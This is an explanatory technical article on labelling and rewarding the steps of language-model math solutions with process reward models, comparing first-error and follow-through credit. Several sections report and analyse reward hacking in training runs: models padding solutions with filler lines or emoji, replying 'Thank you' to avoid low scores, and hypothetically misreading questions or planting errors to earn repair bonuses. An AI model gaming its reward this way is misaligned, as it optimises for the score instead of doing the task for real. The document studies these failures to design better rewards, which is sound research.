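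Labelling the soundness of each step also loses information about how many separate mistakes the models made. In Hard2Verify, 780 of the 1,860 steps are incorrect. That total could come from a few early mistakes carried through many later steps or from hundreds of unrelated ones, which are different problems for someone trying to improve a model.

Labeling by local validity alone has the opposite weakness, because it gives "x = 5.25" in the uncorrected solution the same label as "x = 14" in a correct one. A student who used a PRM trained on such labels to check their last line would get a high score for a wrong answer.

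A better annotation would record whether each step is valid, which earlier lines it uses, and whether it retracts a line. A program could then work out soundness and the labels under the first four rules in the table. Labels that stop at the first mistake can't be converted into these records because they contain nothing about the later steps. A builder who kept the fuller record could change the labeling rule without paying for new annotations.

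A serious objection to labeling the steps after the first error is the extra work for human annotators. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench average 8.6 steps, and many of their first errors come between the second step and the sixth. An annotator who continued past the error would often have to check several more steps, each against a wrong value. Language models can do much of this work more cheaply. *AudioProcessBench* used two of them to label 23,497 steps, with people spot-checking the cases where the models' labels matched and reviewing the others. The models' labels also contain mistakes, so some of the work shifts to checking them.

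### How the convention affects benchmark scores

If builders follow different labeling rules, a PRM can score lower on a benchmark because it learned a different convention. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LeanPRM* when they tested models that check mathematical proofs.

To create training labels without human annotators, the researchers had a language model write each proof in mathematical prose and pair every step with a formal version in Lean. Lean then checked the formal steps. The researchers labelled the steps before the first failure as correct, and the failing step and every later step as incorrect. A second language model looked for failures caused by the formal notation rather than the mathematics, and the researchers removed the proofs with such failures. This left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

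Lean could probably supply validity labels for some of the later steps too. It accepts a placeholder for a missing proof, so a builder could put one in the failing step and have Lean check the rest as if that step's claim had been proved. But a false claim may contradict something else in the proof, and any statement could then be proved from the contradiction.

Instead, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained their verifier to mark every later step wrong. For a proof with an error, the verifier's reward is

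r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

where R_c is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if its verdict on the whole proof is right and 0 otherwise. On the uncorrected fraction problem, steps 2 to 4 are incorrect under this convention. A verifier that flagged step 2 and accepted the valid algebra after it would have R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/3, and would get 0.53. One that flagged all three steps would get 1.

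On PRMBench, the same behaviour would lower the verifier's score. The benchmark's usual score combines two F1 values, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. If the answer key marks only step 2 of a four-step solution wrong, a verifier that flags steps 2, 3 and 4 gets 0.5 on both, although it has found the only native error, while a verifier that flags only step 2 gets 1 on both. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues noticed that the usual score would penalise every model for following their labelling instructions, so they measured how often each model found the first error instead. That makes their comparison fairer, but their PRMBench figures can't be compared with scores reported in the usual way.

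Conventions about what counts as an error may also matter. The verifier trained on Lean's labels beat one trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks, but lost by 8.1 points on ProcessBench. In the Lean data, a step counts as wrong if it lacks a justification. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts only if it affects whether the solution is valid. The researchers think this difference explains most of the gap, though they haven't tested it. The PRM800K verifier also had another advantage on ProcessBench, because the solutions there resemble its training data.

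One proof in their own benchmark is a clearer example. Its 19 steps end by introducing a symbol for a sum, without reaching the conclusion. Four commercial models accepted every step, which counts as a failure because the benchmark treats the last step of an unfinished argument as incorrect. The models were wrong if the question was whether the theorem had been proved, but their answer was defensible if it was whether step 19 contained a mistake, since that step only named a sum.

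## What a model learns when later steps earn reward

Suppose a developer gives a model +1 for each step labelled correct and −1 for each step labelled wrong, then adds up the rewards. A correct four-step solution to the fraction problem earns 4. The solution that miscopies 2/5 as 3/5 in step 2 and ends with 5.25 earns 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 with follow-through credit. If every step after the mistake counts as wrong, it earns 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2. The correct solution earns more either way, so training should favour it.

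That can change if the model ends the flawed solution with ten lines that are valid but add nothing, such as "5x means five times x". With follow-through credit, these lines raise the reward from 2 to 12, three times what the short correct solution earns. If every step after the error counts as wrong, the same lines lower the reward to −12.

Marking later steps wrong doesn't prevent padding, though, because the model can put the idle lines before the error, where they count as correct. The flawed solution then earns 8, again more than the short correct one.

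| Solution | Sum, follow-through | Sum, later steps wrong | Average, follow-through | Average, later steps wrong | Minimum, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four steps | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed, four steps | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Flawed, ten idle lines at the end | 12 | −12 | 0.86 | −0.86 | −1 |
| Flawed, ten idle lines before the slip | 12 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.57 | −1 |

If the reward is the average of the step scores, a flawed solution can't score higher than a correct one, but adding filler lines still reduces the effect of an error. Using the minimum step score instead means that padding doesn't raise the reward, and the choice between the two labelling rules doesn't affect a solution's total. The minimum also gives a solution with one error the same reward as a solution with three.

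Examination boards give follow-through marks without encouraging padding because a mark scheme has a fixed number of marks, so a candidate gains nothing by adding ten unnecessary lines. When the number of rewards has no limit, a model can earn more by padding its reasoning, and follow-through credit gives it more places to do so.

The labels also affect how much training penalizes each step. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly credit each step with its own reward plus all the later ones, a total called the return. If a slip in step 2 of a 20-step solution makes the final answer wrong, that step's return falls by 2 with follow-through credit and by 38 if all later steps count as wrong. A slip in step 20 that makes the answer equally wrong lowers that step's return by 2 under either rule.

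### Padding in real training runs

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Rewarding only right answers raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added a PRM's step scores to the reward, the model learned to pad its solutions. Its accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and later fell further.

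The model had learned to write many short steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Plug numbers into formula", which the PRM scored above 0.9. It later filled its solutions with single words and emoji. The PRM scored the line "Step ready" at only 0.12, but no score was below zero, so every extra line added to the return. One such solution had a return of 146. A right answer was worth 5, so six steps scored at 0.9 were worth more than solving the problem.

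This PRM's labels came from rollouts, and a step counted as correct if any of eight continuations reached the right answer. The experiment is evidence against adding up step scores, whatever the labelling rule, but only indirect evidence against follow-through credit, because the PRM did not use follow-through labels.

Gao and colleagues tested several remedies on artificially padded solutions. Dividing the reward by the number of steps, or charging a fixed penalty per step, could still favour a solution that repeated its last sentence many times. Two other changes worked better:

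- **Clip** subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one loses something.
- **Delta** subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. When the algorithm adds up the later rewards, they cancel, leaving the step's own score and the reward for a right answer. The last step gets only the answer reward.

Suppose a PRM with follow-through labels scores the four steps of the flawed solution at 0.95, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9. If the scores are simply summed, the slip in step 2 has a return of 0.05 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.85, mostly from the valid algebra after it. Under Delta, the slip's return is 0.05 and step 3's is 0.9. Delta could therefore let a developer credit the algebra without rewarding the earlier slip, though Gao and colleagues did not test it with follow-through labels. With both changes, their model reached 31.4% on MATH, less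 than one point above training on answers alone.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) limits padding by merging neighbouring steps that have the same label and giving each merged block one reward. Under follow-through labels, the flawed fraction solution would have three blocks, earning +1, −1 and +1. Ten idle lines at the end would join the last block and earn no extra reward.

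### Using the worst step as the reward

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also attribute padding to summing step scores, and they use the minimum instead. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero. In the flawed fraction solution with follow-through labels, steps 1 and 2 get −1, and steps 3 and 4 get 0. The valid algebra is neither rewarded nor penalized, but the correct first step is penalized as much as the slip.

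They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they rewarded the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. Using the lowest step score instead raised the average to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from rewarding correct answers alone. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3, but nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a small benchmark where the score rose from 60 to 82.5.

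Under summation, the model collapsed by learning to plan without solving anything, because the PRM gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to incorrect steps that carried it out. Gao and colleagues saw padding instead.

To fit the minimum into ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues give each step's reward r a weight:

r* = r × exp(−r/T) / Σ exp(−r/T)

The sum runs over all the steps, and T was 0.1 in the experiments. A small T puts almost all the weight on the lowest reward. With follow-through labels, the weighted rewards for the flawed solution are about 0, −1, 0 and 0. If every later step counts as wrong, three steps tie for lowest and the rewards are 0, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Both sets add up to −1, but in the second case step 3 has a return of −2/3 and step 4 has a return of −1/3, so the labelling rule still affects what the model learns about those two steps.

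When the PRM supplied the whole reward, using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At about update 270, the model began giving replies such as "Thank you", or nothing. The PRM's score for a line did not depend on whether anything followed it, and a polite line contains no mistakes. A model can avoid a low minimum by attempting nothing, and it can inflate a sum by writing too much. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites other cases of both, in which models added correct but unnecessary steps or wrote very few steps, without answering more questions correctly.

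Checking some of the answers was only a partial safeguard. In another run, with the process rewards doubled, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions. Their answers were still correct, so the answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Scores that can't recover from an error

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use a first-error rule in a different way, which they call conditional reward modelling. Their reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the first mistake, given that every step before it was right. The probability that the solution is still correct after t steps is then

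S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

No factor can exceed 1, so S can fall but never rise. The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), which is zero for one that is certainly right and negative for any other step.

Suppose h is 0.95 for the slip in the fraction problem and 0.02 for every other step. Then S falls from 0.98 to 0.049 at the slip and ends at 0.047. The penalty is 3.0 for the slip and 0.02 for each other step. Ten idle lines would add another 0.2 to the penalty, so adding them would not increase the model's reward.

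The total stays low after the first error, but the valid algebra in step 3 barely lowers it further. h(3) is the probability that step 3 goes wrong if steps 1 and 2 were right, so an accurate h(3) would be small. This is close to follow-through credit, except that the most a valid later step can earn is zero. The training method doesn't guarantee this result, because the labels give the position of the first error and put little constraint on h after it.

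Zhang and colleagues started from the same Qwen model as Cheng and colleagues and compared reward models without checking any answers during training. The model trained with their method, conditional reward modelling, scored 77.8% on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 76.0% for the minimum method and 71.6% for an ordinary PRM. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition, the scores were 43.3%, 26.6% and 10.0%, but that test has only 30 problems. With the ordinary PRM, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the output became almost entirely repetitive. Neither problem appeared with conditional reward modelling.

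The method assumes that a solution can't reach the right answer after entering a wrong state. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises that assumption and adds a probability that a later step repairs the error.

### Paying for progress

Another approach rewards a step for how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose a model's chances of reaching 14, estimated from rollouts, are as follows:

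| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.80 | Starting point |
| 2. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 3. 5x = 9x − 21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4. x = 5.25 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 5. Step 2 should have had 2/5, so x = 14 | 0.95 | +0.80 |

The slip loses 0.6, the valid work after it earns about nothing, and the repair earns 0.8. The total is 0.15, which is the final chance minus the starting chance. An idle line that leaves the chance unchanged earns nothing. A model can't gain reward by making a slip and then repairing it, because the loss offsets the gain.

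This cancellation underlies potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards (1 if there is no discount). The behaviour that was best under the original reward is still best under the new one. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

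Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper include an example of a failure that potential-based shaping prevents. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. With a potential, the program would have lost the reward it gained by moving closer when it moved away again.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests using the fraction of steps that are logically valid as the potential. For the flawed fraction solution, that potential is 1 after step 1, then 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Steps 3 and 4 therefore earn +1/6 and +1/12, which is a form of follow-through credit. To leave the best behaviour unchanged, the potential must end at the same value for every solution, usually zero, so the developer has to subtract the remaining 3/4 at the end. The credit may help the model learn faster, but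 a wrong answer still earns nothing overall.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used the change in the chance of success as a reward for language models. Using the model's own chance of success would have produced the same training updates as rewarding right answers, so they used that of a different model, which they call the prover.

The choice of prover matters because a very strong one can recover from almost any error. If a model succeeds from some point with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In the table, the slip lowers p from 0.8 to 0.2. With four attempts, the chance of success falls from 0.998 to 0.59, but with 32 it stays above 0.999, so the slip makes almost no difference. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, rather than by how much each step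 changed that chance, the model learned only to rephrase the question. A prover weaker than the model could still help.

In their main training experiments, on Google's 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, adding progress rewards to an outcome reward model improved accuracy by over 7% and needed about a sixth as many samples. They attribute part of the gain to rewarding good steps inside failed solutions, which an outcome reward would have discouraged. Their method gives each step a bonus for its own progress but not for the progress of later steps, so the bonuses don't cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. The 1999 guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply.

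Progress rewards don't solve the problem that follow-through credit is meant to solve. If the solver had expanded the wrong equation incorrectly and written 5x = 9x − 20, the chance of success would probably still have been about 0.2. Valid and invalid work would both have earned about zero, so the model would have learned nothing about its algebra. Direct measurements of progress are also noisier than rollout labels, because each one is the difference between two estimates.

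### Should training reward valid work after a slip?

The best argument for follow-through credit in training is that it avoids discouraging a model from using sound methods after an earlier error. How much this matters depends on how often the model makes errors. Suppose a share s of attempts already contain an error by some step, and each step earns +1 or −1. Under follow-through, valid work at that step always earns 2 more than invalid work. If everything after an error counts as wrong, valid work earns 1 − 2s on average and invalid work earns −1, so the difference is 2(1 − s).

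When 30% of attempts contain an earlier error, the difference is 1.4, which should still be enough to teach the skill. When 95% do, the difference is only 0.1. The first-error rule therefore does little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones it removes most of the information about later steps.

The effect also depends on the training algorithm. If the algorithm compares each step's reward with the reward predicted from that point, and the prediction reflects the earlier slip, then valid algebra that is marked wrong gets neither credit nor blame. Many developers instead use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. The version of GRPO for step rewards, which He and colleagues describe, compares each reward with the average over all the steps in the group. Valid algebra marked wrong after a slip then gets a below-average reward, and training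 makes it less probable.

Outcome rewards have a similar weakness on hard problems. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gives them all the same reward, which doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got no reward on any attempt for 45.6% of problems in MATH and 82.9% in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

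The method uses a process reward model (PRM) only when every attempt at a problem fails, and it then compares the attempts by their step scores. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the reward depends only on whether the final answers are correct. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Follow-through labels would be most useful in such a system. If two attempts at the fraction problem both miscopy 2/5, but one continues with valid algebra and the other makes two more mistakes, a first-error rule gives them the same labels. With follow-through labels, step 3 has a return of 2 in the first attempt and −2 in the second.

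However, Agrawal and colleagues also add up the scores of later steps. They prove that raising or rescaling all the rewards for a problem in the same way can't affect training, which rules out one kind of reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover padding, because ten extra lines in one attempt raise the totals only in that attempt. So with follow-through labels, their method would still need a limit on how much a long attempt could earn.

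The main objection to follow-through credit is that it rewards a model for continuing confidently from an error. After the slip, multiplying out the wrong equation earns the same +1 as multiplying out the right one. Those rewards don't encourage the model to stop and check the question, whereas an outcome reward would penalise it for answering 5.25.

A model might even learn to misread hard questions. Suppose a problem takes six steps, and the model gets each of them right half the time. An honest attempt then earns 0 on average. If the model instead misreads the question as an easier one in step 1 and gets the other five steps right, it earns −1 + 5 = 4. Examination boards limit marks for work that an error has made easier, but a PRM that checks only whether each step follows from the previous ones would give those five steps full credit. This strategy also gains the most reward on problems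 the model can't yet solve, where follow-through credit could help most.

Concerns like these have led some researchers to give no credit for reasoning when the final answer is wrong. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains models to judge other models' answers, and rewards the quality of a judge's reasoning only when its verdict is right. It argues that rewarding the reasoning behind wrong verdicts can "decouple process from outcome and invite reward hacking". So that the judge can still learn from a wrong verdict, *EnGRICH* gives it hints about the points it should have considered and has it try again. The second attempt can earn a reward if its verdict is right.

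*Orchard* (2026) makes the opposite choice for coding agents. It scores an agent's whole record of work, as independently as possible of whether the final code passed the tests. The score covers habits such as writing a test that reproduces the bug and taking failed tests seriously, so an agent with good habits can earn some credit for a failed attempt. But a high score requires the agent to check its work, which gives it less incentive to carry on without checking than if the score covered only the validity of each step.

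Follow-through credit would also depend on how well the PRM judges later steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a PRM rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so PRMs trained on it are poorly prepared to judge the steps that follow.

None of these experiments compared follow-through labels with first-error labels while keeping everything else the same. The arithmetic supports a limited trial in which follow-through credit applies only when every attempt fails, has a fixed maximum, and excludes work that an error made easier. The last condition is the hardest to automate because the PRM would have to judge how difficult the remaining work is.

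### Choosing among finished solutions

The case for follow-through credit is much weaker when a PRM only picks the best of several finished solutions. A user who wants the numerator can't use 5.25, even if the algebra that produced it is valid. Picking a solution also doesn't train the model, so denying credit for valid later steps can't weaken its good habits.

If the developer ranks solutions by the minimum or the product of the step scores, the labelling rule matters mainly when the PRM can miss an error. Suppose the PRM has a 60% chance of flagging any step that its labelling rule counts as wrong. With follow-through labels, only the slip counts as wrong, so the PRM has a 60% chance of rejecting the solution. If steps 3 and 4 also count as wrong, the PRM has three chances to reject it, and the probability rises to 94% if they are independent. They won't be fully independent, because a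 PRM that misses the miscopied 3/5 may well accept what follows. But an odd result, such as a fractional numerator, still gives the PRM another chance to detect the problem.

Conditional reward modelling suits choosing among sampled solutions because it estimates whether a whole solution is correct. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per MATH500 problem from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Conditional reward modelling picked a correct one 56.6% of the time, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary PRM and 45.2% for taking the most common answer. A perfect selector would have reached 84.6%, so the reward models often failed to pick a correct solution when the samples included one.

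Some systems use a PRM to choose among unfinished solutions and continue only the most promising. Setlur and colleagues found that this works better when the score combines the chance of success with recent progress. If the score ignores progress, the search can keep a solution whose latest step made it worse and drop one whose latest step made it much better. Under their combined score, valid algebra after an uncorrected slip is no reason to continue a solution, because it doesn't make success more likely.

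### How developers use step-level rewards in 2026

Outcome rewards are still the norm in published work on training models to reason. Gan and colleagues (September 2026) describe final-answer correctness as the typical reward, and He and colleagues report that interest in process rewards declined after outcome-based training produced strong results.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the R1 project from its technical report, DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early on and gave them up for three reasons. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a PRM also led to reward hacking and required a separate retraining pipeline.

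*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a later DeepSeek model with more than one kind of reward. Where answers were easy to check, the company used simple rules or software tests. For other tasks, it wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response, and had the model itself score attempts against them. DeepSeek is only one developer, and the companies with the strongest models publish less about their rewards.

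Rubrics can reward parts of a response without counting its steps. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), a language model checks each response against every criterion in a rubric. The main criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, and some faults carry penalties. The reward is the weighted share of points earned, with a minimum of zero. This method is much closer to an examination mark scheme than a PRM is. The number of criteria is fixed, so a model can't earn more just by adding valid lines.

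Anyone who writes such a rubric has to decide, as an examination board does, whether correct work that follows from an earlier error earns credit. A criterion such as "solves the equation correctly" could refer to the right equation or to the one the model wrote. They could allow follow-through on that criterion and require the right answer on another, as the College Board does point by point.

Researchers are still actively studying PRMs, mostly in experiments on small models. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly apply them to agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and builds one for data analysis. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives step rewards for agents that work over many turns, without training a separate PRM for each task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes systems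 that combine step scores with a judgment of the whole response, but notes that developers must still decide what counts as a step.

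## Credit for noticing and repairing an error

After reaching x = 5.25, the solver of the fraction problem could continue, perhaps by calculating that the denominator is 8.75, or go back and correct the miscopied 3/5. With steps worth +1 or −1, as before, follow-through credit gives either step +1 because both are valid. If every step after an error counts as wrong, either step gets −1. Neither rule rewards a model more for correcting the error than for continuing from it.

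Any incentive to repair has to come from an outcome reward, because only the repair leads to 14.

### Crossed-out work and second attempts

Examiners let candidates replace wrong work without penalty. If a candidate crosses out some working and replaces it, SQA markers look only at the replacement. If the candidate doesn't replace it, they mark the crossed-out work, as long as they can read it.

AQA has a similar rule, under which a student can lose marks by crossing out correct work. In one of its examples, the answer 42 is worth three marks. A student who writes 18 + 24 = 42, crosses it out and leaves 72 ÷ 2 = 36 gets no marks. Another student crosses out their entire response, which includes 18 and 24, and gets two marks for those numbers.

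Candidates who leave several attempts standing do worse. If the attempts use the same strategy and the candidate hasn't identified a final answer, SQA awards the lowest mark among them. If the candidate has tried different valid strategies, SQA finds the lowest mark for each strategy and awards the highest of these. For example, a candidate whose attempts earn 3 and 4 marks with one strategy, and 1 and 5 with another, gets 3. AQA marks the method that leads to the answer on the answer line, or gives the lower mark if that line is blank. Without such rules, a candidate could write down several answers and leave the examiner to find the right one.

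A student who crosses out the last three lines of the fraction problem and reworks them correctly gets all four marks. The repair gains one mark at AQA, where the uncorrected solution would get three, and three marks under a first-error rule, where it would get one. Follow-through marks therefore give students less reason to go back and fix an error, and a student short of time might reasonably start another question instead. But neither board gives a repaired solution more marks than one that was right from the start, so nobody can gain by making a mistake on purpose.

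*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics problems, treats corrections by AI models in much the same way. Each part of a problem earns full credit or none. An otherwise complete answer still earns full credit if the model explicitly corrects an intermediate error, but not if a required argument contains an unresolved contradiction.

Corrections are not a simple sign of skill, either. In *Why crossings-out are important in solving mathematical problems*, the assessment organisation No More Marking examined answers from 362 pupils in England aged 11 and 12. The pupils had to find three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 24 (there are ten). Schools compared the answers with one another, which gave each answer a score from 0 to 100. The share of answers with crossings-out rose over the lower score ranges and fell for scores above 75.

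No More Marking suggests that the weakest pupils tried little because they didn't know how to begin, the strongest were confident of their approach, and those in between experimented. One wrote 698, found that its digits didn't add up to 24, and crossed it out. Pupils with higher scores may also have written more, which could explain the rise but not the fall. The share differed between the four score ranges (chi-squared test, p < 0.01), but this doesn't establish that the fall at the top is real. If it is, rewarding every correction would favour fairly good solvers over the best ones.

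### Labels that let a solution recover

Models trained for long reasoning often go wrong and recover, and many process reward models handle this badly. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, collected two sets of solutions that all had right final answers. One set contained no errors, and the other contained errors that the solver later corrected. They measured how often three PRMs recognised the solutions as correct:

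| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

First-error labels can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Math-Shepherd's labels come from rollouts, which should favour a repaired solution because it is likely to reach the right answer, yet Math-Shepherd's accuracy fell the most. Yang and colleagues also point out that their solutions are much longer than those in existing training sets, so accuracy may have fallen because the PRMs weren't trained on this kind of text.

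They labelled their own training data by two rules:

- **Error propagation.** A step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- **Error cessation.** A step counts as right if it corrects the error or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

This is the "wrong until repaired" rule. After 5.25, continuing from the error would earn −1 and repairing it would earn +1, so these labels favour the repair. Steps 3 and 4 of the fraction problem, which inherit an earlier error, still count as wrong.

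OpenAI's o1 did the labelling. People who checked samples accepted 96.3% of its labels and explanations, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o.

In one example, a model must find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed was 1.6, but the model writes 0.625. The third column below gives o1's labels, and the last gives the labels that follow-through would produce.

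| Steps | What the model writes | Beyond the First Error | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Sets out the problem and the data | Right | Right |
| 5 | Gives Briana's speed as 0.625 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6–7 | Ranks the runners and puts Carla second | Wrong | Right |
| 8 | Rechecks, divides 2.5 by 4 and confirms 0.625 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 | Notices the mistake, finds 1.6 and puts Briana second | Right | Right |
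| 10–11 | Confirms the ranking and answers "Briana" | Right | Right |

In step 8 the model tries to check its work, but the step earns nothing under either rule because the model again divides the wrong way round. Step 6 also contains correct speeds for three other runners, but the whole step is labelled "wrong" because it ends with a ranking that depends on the error.

Yang and colleagues collected 1.7 million training samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM. On the steps of 800 solutions, it achieved an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the next best PRM. A PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 96% of the right steps, but 36% of the steps it accepted were wrong. Skywork's PRM accepted only 35% of the right steps. Some of the new PRM's lead probably comes from a shared convention, because o1 and the human annotators who labelled the test had learned the same two rules.

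The PRM also did well at choosing among 64 solutions to each problem. On MATH500 it picked a right answer 81.6% of the time, against 77.8% for the next best. On the 2024 AIME it tied with Math-Shepherd at 26.7%, or 8 problems out of 30.

To find out how much the later labels helped, the researchers trained another PRM on the same solutions but cut the labels off at the first error. With 64 solutions to choose from, its accuracy on MATH500 was 78.0%, compared with 79.2% for a PRM trained on the full labels. When they added enough solutions to give both PRMs the same number of labels, the cut-off version also reached 79.2%. On the AIME, the full labels led by 23.3% to 16.7%, a difference of two problems. Labels on later steps therefore seem about as useful as any others, with the advantage of coming from solutions the developer already has. The comparison provides little evidence that they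 teach a PRM anything special about repair.

### How rollouts excuse a repaired error

Rollout labels credit a repair, but they can also credit the mistake it fixes. In the earlier illustration, three out of ten continuations from the miscopied 3/5 reached the correct answer, 14. At that rate, a builder who counts a step as right if any of eight continuations succeeds would pass the miscopied fraction 94% of the time.

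*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in two stages. First, a language model checks whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly revises or rejects the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the fraction problem, all three successes would become failures, and step 2 would count as wrong. A continuation that returns to 2/5 without comment could still count as evidence for 3/5, because the check covers only explicit corrections.

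The second stage deals with the remaining errors, such as correct steps marked wrong because the model failed later. The researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels and compare its scores with those labels. Where the two differ by more than a threshold, the PRM's score replaces the label. They then train again, lowering the threshold each time, from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

The first stage raised the F1 of the rollout labels, measured against human labels from PRM800K, from 0.521 to 0.685 for solutions by one general-purpose model. The gains were smaller for solutions by most mathematics-specialised models. A PRM trained on the original labels had an average F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench. The first stage raised this to 44.3 and the second to 57.4.

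The benefit for choosing answers was smaller. With eight solutions per problem from a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 75.9% after both stages. Choosing the most common answer, which needs no PRM, gave 75.8% accuracy. Xie and colleagues didn't try their PRM in reinforcement learning.

Their method also lowers the scores of valid steps that use an error. In one solution, a model wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime, then adds 3 to get 484. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels scored the false claim at 88.9 out of 100 and the addition at 61.5. After both stages, the scores fell to 35.8 and 28.7. The addition is correct arithmetic, so a PRM that gave follow-through credit would have scored it highly.

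### When it pays to plant an error

If repairs earn a bonus, a model might learn to make mistakes in order to fix them. Suppose a solver correctly writes 2/5, then claims that it should be 3/5, then changes it back. The detour adds a wrong line and a repair. It raises the expected reward if

q(s + b) > p + (1 − q)L

Here s is the usual reward for a right step, b is the bonus for a repair, p is the penalty for a wrong step, q is the chance that the repair succeeds, and L is the reward lost on the rest of the solution if the repair fails.

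If s and p are both 1 and the model always repairs the errors it plants, planting them raises its reward whenever the bonus is above zero. If the bonus is 1 and a failed repair carries a penalty of 5, planting errors raises the expected reward only for a model that repairs more than 86% of them. Capable models therefore have the most to gain. When a PRM's scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward is their sum, a wrong step takes almost nothing away from the total, so the detour, like other padding, raises the reward even without a bonus.

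*M3-AD* (2026), which trains models to spot defects in industrial products, includes a reward of this general kind. The model earns it only when reflection turns a wrong prediction into a right one. To discourage pointless or harmful reflection, there is a small penalty when reflection achieves nothing and a larger one when it makes a right prediction wrong. A model that doesn't reflect gets zero. Taken alone, this reward is highest for a model that guesses wrong and then corrects itself, so a right first guess needs to earn enough from other rewards to make up the difference.

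Progress rewards avoid the problem, because a solver loses as much by planting an error as it later gains by repairing it. Another option is to score only the lines that the solver hasn't withdrawn, as the examiners do. With follow-through credit and steps worth +1 or −1, the uncorrected fraction solution earns 2. If the solver withdraws the last three lines and replaces them correctly, it earns 4, the same as a solution that was right from the start, so repairing an error raises the score but planting one to repair doesn't. However, the PRM would have to identify which lines a correction withdraws, and a model would lose nothing for a careless mistake that it later fixed.

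### Training models to correct themselves

In the first experiments in training self-correction, models had the opposite problem and stopped correcting anything. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH and then look for mistakes in its answers. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

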